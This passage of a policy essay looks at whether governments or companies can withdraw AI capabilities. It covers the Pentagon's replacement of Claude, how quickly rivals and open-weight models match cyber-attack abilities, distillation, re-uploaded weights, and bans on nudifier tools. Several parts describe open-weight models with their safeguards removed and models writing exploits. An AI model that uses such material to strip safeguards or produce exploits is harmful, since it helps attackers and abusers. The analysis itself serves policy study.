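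That estimate probably overstates users' losses from a permanent withdrawal. Someone who ignores a small price difference may not have noticed it, but the formula would count this as attachment to the provider. The figure also comes from open models alone, and OpenRouter's software makes some of the choices. Still, no published estimate for this market justifies treating users' losses as negligible.

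How much the provider loses depends on where its users go. If they fall back on its older models, as the Sonnet launches suggest many would, it keeps much of its revenue. If it has to withdraw all its models, or its customers no longer trust it, nearly all of that revenue goes to rivals. A recall that costs each user a few dollars a month can then ruin the provider, which gives it a strong reason to avoid one.

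In 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's models. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* By April, generals and investors were also calling smaller defence AI companies, according to Stone (2026), *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

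### When even one withdrawal is expensive

Users lose more from a withdrawal if the model is far ahead of its rivals. If it had 90 per cent of choices, they would lose 2.30 units, about eight times the loss from the first withdrawal in the example. Mythos 5 may have been such a model in June for the most skilled hacking work. But Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its position for only a few months. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counts eight developers that have reached the economic frontier, the best available combinations of quality and price, up from two developers three years earlier. Users who lose the leading model therefore seldom wait long for something as good.

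Withdrawing one model also hurts users more if rivals lack the computing capacity to take them on. In the four-provider example, each surviving provider has to serve about a third more people. If it can't, it has to raise prices, slow down or turn customers away, and users lose much more than the formula's estimate. Fradkin leaves the effect of capacity limits open. Demirer and colleagues found faint evidence of such limits, as providers' models tended to run more slowly when demand was higher. The risk is smaller for popular open-weight models, since any company with enough chips can host them. In late 2025 at least ten companies offered each of 14 open models, while most closed models had a single provider.

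Finally, a withdrawal is disruptive when customers have built the model into systems that are hard to change, as the Pentagon had. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, and until early 2026 Claude was the only model the department had authorised for it. Palantir, a defence software company, had also made Claude part of its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort intelligence and identify possible targets. In the terms set out earlier, the set *S* of systems the military could use for classified work had one member, so withdrawing Claude would have withdrawn the capability from the military, even though other customers could still buy many other chatbots.

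In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Ma (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said leaders had a "whoa moment" after the January raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael feared that the company might cut off access in the middle of a fight. Talks then broke down over Anthropic's insistence on barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to remove its products.

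A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple. But each connection between Claude and other software had to be removed separately, and a replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Experienced users had also learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers to double-check, and after a switch they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, worried about a slightly higher risk in the early stages that staff would rely too much on the machine.

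Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set out the terms in a memo on 6 March. According to CBS News, the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their defence work. Units could seek exemptions only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". Eleven days later the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

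Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but Davies's first memo moved it to 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, from April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago".

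On 25 September a federal appeals court let the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label stand despite Anthropic's legal challenge (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). In a separate, earlier case, a judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally against Anthropic over the company's criticism of how AI is used (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*).

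On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the department had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. According to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If Sankar is right, the phase-out took a little over seven months.

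The people who say the change cost nothing have reasons to say so. Sankar also credited Palantir's growth to customers' ability to switch models, so he had a commercial interest in presenting the change as painless. Michael, who led the talks that failed, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. If that is true, the gap *v*(*m*) − *v*(*b*) was negative for them and the Pentagon had been overpaying for Claude out of habit. Neither man offered measurements. An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously said that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours' work on government systems. That doesn't settle the matter either, because the official blamed features that the Pentagon's own AI platform lacked, such as the ability to build agents, not the quality of the new models.

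Michael said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake, and that he wanted several suppliers for redundancy. The department could fix the mistake without much visible disruption because it kept using Claude while it brought in the replacements. If Anthropic had cut off access in March, the military would have lost Claude in the middle of a war, with its replacement at least a month away.

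## How quickly does a capability spread from one provider to many?

Replication lag is the time between one provider first offering a capability and another provider offering it. In the earlier notation, it runs from when the first system in *S* scores θ or more until another provider's system does. Once the lag ends, the first provider can no longer withdraw the capability by withdrawing its own model.

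Other providers can take much longer to match one ability of a model than another, as happened in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5.

### Sixteen days for one ability, eighty for another

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack unaided. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

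Suppose a model meets the threshold θ if it finishes this attack at least once in ten attempts. The table shows which providers could offer that capability over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Developers whose models pass | Withdrawing Mythos Preview would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Anthropic | the model and the capability |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | Anthropic, OpenAI | only the model |
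| 16 July | The Chinese developer Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | at least three | only the model |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights | at least three, plus anyone able to run the weights | only the model |

Another company matched the capability in 16 days. Anthropic had estimated that it would take another company six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A week after GPT-5.5 was released, UK AISI reported that the model had completed The Last Ones, a cyber evaluation, in 2 of 10 runs. Kimi K3 later completed it in 1 of 10 runs, and by then four publicly released closed models had also completed it, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

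Neither leading company offered the full ability to everyone. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, and OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public GPT-5.5 and kept the less restricted versions for vetted defenders. The table therefore shows what the models could do, which is more than an ordinary customer could get them to do.

The ability to write exploits took longer to spread. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it builds from each. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 and Opus 4.8 38. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on this test with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards*. GPT-5.6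 Sol reached its first partners on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

When the US government issued its order on 12 June, OpenAI already had a model that could finish The Last Ones, so the order could not remove that capability. But nobody outside Anthropic had yet matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. If the shutdown covered Mythos Preview as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not make clear, the government withdrew that capability for two weeks, until GPT-5.6 reached its first users. At least eight other models could already produce the lesser exploit that had prompted the order.

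Sometimes nobody knows whether another provider has caught up. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on this network, so OpenAI may be the only provider with this ability or one of several.

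### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most measurements of replication lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. The evaluator gives both the same tests, finds the earlier closed model that the open one matches, and counts the time between their releases. The research group Epoch AI and the US government's testing office, CAISI (2026), both did this in May 2026, and CAISI repeated it in July. The first public estimate from the UK institute AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also appeared in July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), give later estimates.

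| Measured by | Month in 2026 | Open-weight model | Abilities | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | the best on each day | general | 4 |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 |
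| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | about 3 |

Epoch AI estimated that from 1 January to 28 May the best open-weight model lagged the leading closed model by four months on average. It compared models on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and measured the time since the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them from many random resamples of the data and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This rule is generous to open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

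Even with one index, the lag depends on which closed model one counts from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November (153.5). Counting from GPT-5 gives more than eight months, which overstates the lag because Kimi K2.6 had already passed that model, while counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives five months, which understates it because Kimi K2.6 had not yet caught up. For this reason scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth trend line through each group of models and measure the distance between the lines, but concedes that this hides sudden jumps.

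CAISI uses a method from educational testing and treats the models as students sitting the same exam. Model *i* has an ability *a*(*i*), task *j* has a difficulty *d*(*j*), and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*d*(*j*) − *a*(*i*))).

CAISI estimates how able each model is and how difficult each task is by finding the values that best fit the test results. Its May study gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

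AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 self-contained hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few networks.

The estimates show no steady trend. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so on its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months in 2026. The lag also varies widely by developer. On Raschka's list, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on the same date that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

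A lag in months matters more when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. If it doubled every two months, the same lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks more than four times as long.

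### Why a measured lag can mislead

The most common source of error in estimating the lag is the choice of benchmarks, as the estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro show. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with closed models only two months older. DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six months, and CAISI put it at eight. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some with unpublished questions, which developers could not have trained on. One of these is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it and Opus 4.6 scored 60, although the two were only five points apart on a well-known public test of software engineering.

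Other open models show this difference too. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found that they lagged closed models by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open developers tune their models more aggressively to the public benchmarks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, also found Kimi K3 brittle despite scores close to those of the leading closed models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi's developer, Moonshot.

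Two other things make the lag look shorter than it is. Easy tests can't separate strong models. In CAISI's May study, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent or more on three mathematics competitions. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so comparing released models leaves out any they hold back. This second error matters less for a withdrawal, because an unreleased model has no outside users to cut off.

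Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The gap it measured might also shrink if a skilled user adapted the weights for hacking, which the developer of an open-weight model can't prevent.

Safeguards distort the comparison more. CAISI tested the hacking skills of the closed American models with their outer safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks. An attacker without special access may therefore get more help from an open model that is six months behind than from the leading closed model. For that attacker, the open model may be the first provider of the capability.

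A model can also trail the best ones and still be good enough to do damage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its researchers found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

A single company loses control of a capability as soon as a second hosted provider offers it. For The Last Ones that took 16 days, and the first known success by a Moonshot model came 100 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. The lag to open-weight models instead measures how long it takes until no provider can withdraw the capability, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

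### Results that two companies reached together

Sometimes there is hardly any lag between providers. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of short conditions, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had built many other results on it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

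In early December the two companies jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same weakness.

Judging by these dates, neither company could have kept the ability to make such discoveries out of the world by shelving its own model. The dates are an imperfect guide, because a company that hears of a rival's result has good reason to publish its own at once, so discoveries made months apart can appear together. The cryptography announcement was also coordinated. But Anthropic made its 3-SAT discovery at most ten days before OpenAI published, and OpenAI must have found its result before publishing it.

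A discovery also spreads differently from a model's skill. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the hypothesis within days of the first, and anyone who reads a proof can use it, even if the model that found it is withdrawn. The companies could still withhold information about the cryptographic weaknesses, but keeping it from spreading required both of them to do so.

### How capabilities spread

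The 16 days between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were too few for OpenAI to have copied the capability. Few people could use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI needed more than two weeks to train, test and release a model, so it must have been close to the same capability already. Developers train networks of broadly similar design on overlapping text, then train them further on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so their models tend to gain similar abilities when trained with similar amounts of computing power.

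AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* provides evidence that progress is shared across developers. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was producing the trend. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came from different companies, then both rose well above the trend within weeks of each other. A developer can do almost nothing to slow this kind of spread, because its rivals are not learning from its work. It can delay its own release, which postpones the start of the lag between its release and its rivals' and gives them more time to catch up.

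Developers also learn from published methods, so keeping a training method secret works only until someone else works out a similar one and publishes it. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek published its method and the model's weights, and OpenAI's secrecy then did much less to keep other developers from building similar models.

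Distillation lets a developer copy a capability without knowing the method that produced it. The developer sends a stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of questions and records the answers. It then trains its own model, called the student, to give high probability to each recorded answer, word by word. This avoids much of the trial and error that went into the teacher, but the student may acquire some of the teacher's faults. Unlike parallel development, distillation can't begin until the teacher is available, so the lag is at least the time needed to collect answers, train on them and release the result.

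A developer that controls access to its model can slow distillation by limiting how much one customer may ask, closing accounts that send suspicious volumes, or showing only a summary of the model's reasoning. Each measure also inconveniences legitimate customers, some of whom have good reasons to send millions of requests. None of these measures works once a good open-weight model exists, because anyone can privately use that model as the teacher.

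Safeguards may limit what one model can learn from another's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. In 41 tries in the joint UK and US tests, Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target machine. The most capable models did so in 20 of 41 tries on average. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from American models, the public versions of those models would have refused many requests for exploits, leaving few examples to copy. That would give developers a reason to block such answers even when a single one does little harm. But the tests don't show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, and a shortage of computing power or suitable training tasks would explain the result equally well.

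Distillation is only one explanation for how Chinese developers keep up. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest reason for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at building models, having worked on the GLM line longer than almost any competitor has worked on its own. The first GLM model dates from March 2021, before ChatGPT. Z.ai would keep that experience even if it lost access to American models.

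Staff who change employers carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and which settings made a large training run stable. A developer can pay people to stay, make them sign confidentiality agreements and let each team see only its own part of the work, though this last measure also slows the developer's own research. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

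As training costs fall, developers that could not have afforded to be first can build similar models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the computation by these estimates. Better training methods and distillation could each explain the saving, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

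Running the models also gets cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. A company that withholds its methods still cannot keep computing expensive for everyone else.

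## What would it take to withdraw a capability that many providers offer?

To end a capability, a government would have to close the hosted services that offer it, then deal with the copies of open-weight models on other people's machines and the modified versions users have made. It would also have to stop anyone from training a replacement. Each step is harder than the last, because more people have to comply and the government knows less about who they are.

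### Services, copies and modified copies

Hosted services have owners and locations that a government can identify. Only a few companies run the leading closed models, and in June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off two of them after receiving one letter. A popular open-weight model may have ten or more hosts in several countries. A government can order the hosts on its own territory to stop and make internet providers block the others, but users can get around a block with software that makes them appear to be abroad.

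Copies of the weights are much harder to deal with. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had missed the company's required testing for toxic, or abusive, output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and they put it back on the code and model sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face. The hosting company OctoAI had also begun to offer it. After Microsoft's withdrawal, OctoAI published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, in which it still invited customers to try the model, listed under another name.

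Microsoft withdrew the model about as quickly as it could have, but a few downloads were enough to undo the withdrawal. The people who re-uploaded it were within their rights, because Microsoft's licence let anyone copy and redistribute the model. Much the same happened in August 2024, when the AI company Runway deleted its pages on Hugging Face, including the main public copy of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Other users soon put the model back under a new account.

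Some developers now advertise this permanence. After the June directive, Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, posted that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

A model's size limits how many people can run a private copy, because the weights have to fit in a machine's memory. Users often compress a model so that each parameter takes 4 bits, or half a byte, which reduces its quality somewhat. A model with 20 billion parameters then needs about 10 gigabytes, plus some working space.

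| Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Smallest common machine that holds them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | an ordinary laptop |
| 20 billion | 10 GB | a gaming graphics card |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | a high-end personal computer with 128 GB of memory |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | a data-centre server with eight Nvidia H100 chips |

Alibaba's image model Qwen-Image has 20 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Millions of people own a machine that can run Qwen-Image. A server that can run Kimi K2.5 quickly costs several hundred thousand dollars, so the owners are mostly companies, universities and cloud providers, and a determined government could find many of them. But enthusiasts have run trillion-parameter models slowly on a few linked desktop computers, and someone who can't run a model today can keep the file on an ordinary disk until the hardware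 gets cheaper.

Users also change the models they download. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed open-weight models that people had altered to remove their safeguards, and found that other users had repackaged each altered model 2.4 times on average. These copies remain available after the original is removed. A website can block exact copies of a file by comparing digital fingerprints, but changing a single number in the file produces a different fingerprint. To withdraw the capability, an enforcer would have to test each altered model against the threshold θ, without a complete list of them.

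Even businesses willing to comply would need time. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that removing Chinese open-weight models from American companies later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs want restrictions now, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, and their estimate is a judgement. But the Pentagon, a single customer with a deadline, needed over seven months to replace Claude. The chairs would bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and build up American open models to replace them. That would change the supplier but leave the capability at least as widely available.

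Even if a government removed every copy, developers could train the model again, because the main methods are public. At this stage, a government can control the chips used for training, and the proposals on computing power below all focus on them.

### The campaign against fake nude images

The fullest attempt so far to withdraw an AI capability concerns "nudifiers", tools that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. Hardly anyone defends using them on people who have not consented, and the EU, the UK and the US have all passed laws against some part of the trade. Withdrawal is still difficult because the tools depend on image editing, which has many legitimate uses.

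In January 2026 much of the attention was on Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Qiwei (2026) cites a finding by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, that people used Grok mostly to undress others without their consent. X first limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok a few weeks later still often got sexualised images. X blamed users for their requests, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*.

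xAI could restrict Grok for everybody because it hosts the model. The laws that followed had to deal with providers that did not want to stop.

After the Grok controversy, the UK brought into force an offence of creating a non-consensual intimate image or asking someone to create one. Parliament had passed it in 2025, and Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) describes complaints that the government had been slow to apply it. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, targets the tools used to make such images. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) explains that its offences cover generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material and apply to individuals as well as companies, and that a separate duty requires intimate images to be removed within 48 hours. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*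 (2026) gave police guidance on the new offences. Enforcement has been difficult even in cases about images rather than tools. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymity, platforms' control of the data and national borders can all hinder prosecutions over pictures made with Grok.

The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. It does not restrict the AI tools that can make them. US authorities have also seized some websites that hosted such images.

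The EU went furthest. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. Mantzarlis and a colleague, Benjamin Shultz, also tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None refused it, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two sites sent the photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen. Closing those sites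 would leave Alibaba's open-weight model available to other sites.

The only site that had gone offline appeared to be governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That fits the general pattern, since the EU can most easily reach providers inside the EU. About five-sixths of the ten sites' visits came from outside the EU, so even perfect enforcement there would leave them most of their audience.

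A test on the first day is weak evidence of what a year of enforcement might do. By then, the Commission had sent requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban, according to Grüne (2026), a press release from the country's Green party. The Irish office that will supervise many of the large technology companies was five months old. The test does show that the threat of fines did not drive the operators out, although the EU had published the text in July.

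#### What happened after earlier closures

The closure of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes, provides better evidence. The site shut down on 5 May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what happened next on three other websites.

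Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated how busy each site's deepfake section would have been without the two events. They found the weighted mix of the site's ordinary pornographic sections that best matched the deepfake section's activity before 28 April 2025, and assumed the deepfake section would have kept following that mix. Over the following months, the deepfake section on one site got 737 more posts a week than estimated, a section for AI-generated images on another site got 103 more, and a request board on the forum 4chan got 3,294 more. They repeated the calculation as if each ordinary section had been the one affected, and none of those sections departed from its estimate as sharply. Two other sections of the second site, one for fakes in general and one for celebrities, showed no significant change.

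They conclude that the activity moved to other sites and grew. The evidence that the closure caused the growth is weaker than the evidence that it failed to reduce activity. On the first site the rise began in March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for part of April. Image generators were also improving quickly in 2025, which would have raised activity in the AI sections but not in the ordinary ones, even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

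In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that recreate the likeness of real people. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had organised to save the models first, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under meaningless names. A separate website listed which file was which. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still there more than a week after the first report.

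At least a tenth of the deleted models were publicly available again within weeks. The deletion could still be seen as a partial success, because up to nine-tenths may have become harder to find. But the archivists were still adding to the collection, and the count leaves out private copies.

Gatekeepers restrict a product more effectively when they control the only convenient route to it. In November 2025 the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps made specifically to create nude material in the Apple and Google stores, and concluded that the stores had apparently succeeded in banning them. Its Google search, however, returned lists of nudifier websites among the first results. Search engines are also slow to remove sites that have closed. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, found that search results for 26 members of the European Parliament still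 contained entries from deepfake domains that no longer existed. They want search engines to drop every result from a domain once the authorities have seized it.

None of these measures reaches the models themselves. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) analysed 24,105 such images and videos from 4chan over 41 days and found that open-source models and fine-tuned versions of them dominated production. In July AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined the most popular image-editing tools that users had put on Hugging Face for anyone to try in a browser. Only 3 per cent showed any sign of checking what they produced. Seven of the top nine undressed a woman in a photograph on a plain request, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps*. Hugging Face's rules forbid such images, and Senator Maggie Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to ask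 how the company reviews the tools. Defenders of open-source software reply that Hugging Face neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose, and that holding it responsible would mean holding any cloud company responsible for its customers' conduct. Even if Hugging Face removed all the tools, people who had downloaded the underlying models could keep using those models.

### Laws that act on one model and laws that act on a class

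Most existing powers to withdraw AI systems apply to one model at a time. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has to make its case against that provider, and its decision does not bind providers of equally capable models. The letter to Anthropic in June worked the same way.

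The AI Act's prohibitions in Article 5, by contrast, each describe a kind of system and bind every provider that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based. The nudifier ban is one of them.

| Measure | What it acts on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department letter | two named models from one company | withdrawn on 30 June |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | one general-purpose model at a time | in force |
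| EU AI Act, nudifier ban in Article 5 | any system of the kind, from any provider | applies since 2 December |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | any generator of intimate images or child abuse material | law since 29 April |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | published images | law since May 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | any system at or near a stated level of ability | introduced in September |
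| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others | further development by five companies | filed on 12 November |

Even the nudifier ban does not withdraw the underlying capability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, states that it "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. The ban applies if the provider intends the system to make the prohibited material, or if the system can foreseeably and reproducibly make it without significant technical modification and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A general image editor with good safeguards is therefore legal, even though someone with the weights and some skill could remove the safeguards.

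The regulation also requires a provider to correct its system when people are known to be getting round the safeguards, but only as far as is reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. The legislators seem to have accepted that a developer cannot correct copies it no longer controls. The ban also does not cover private individuals who make such images at home, because the AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use. They may still be breaking another law, depending on the country. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to fully cover the misuse of open-weight models.

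The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) went a step further for child sexual abuse material by making AI models optimised to produce it illegal in themselves. Police who find such a model on a suspect's computer don't have to prove what the suspect made with it. This is probably as close as a law can come to withdrawing copies from private machines. It still depends on finding the machines, and it applies to models adapted for this purpose, which have no legitimate users to object.

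The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover a much wider class of systems. As an American bill, it could make American hosts close their services and American developers stop training, but it would not reach Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish their weights in China. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, according to the Reason article on the bill. Those abilities may not yet fully exist, so there would be less to withdraw.

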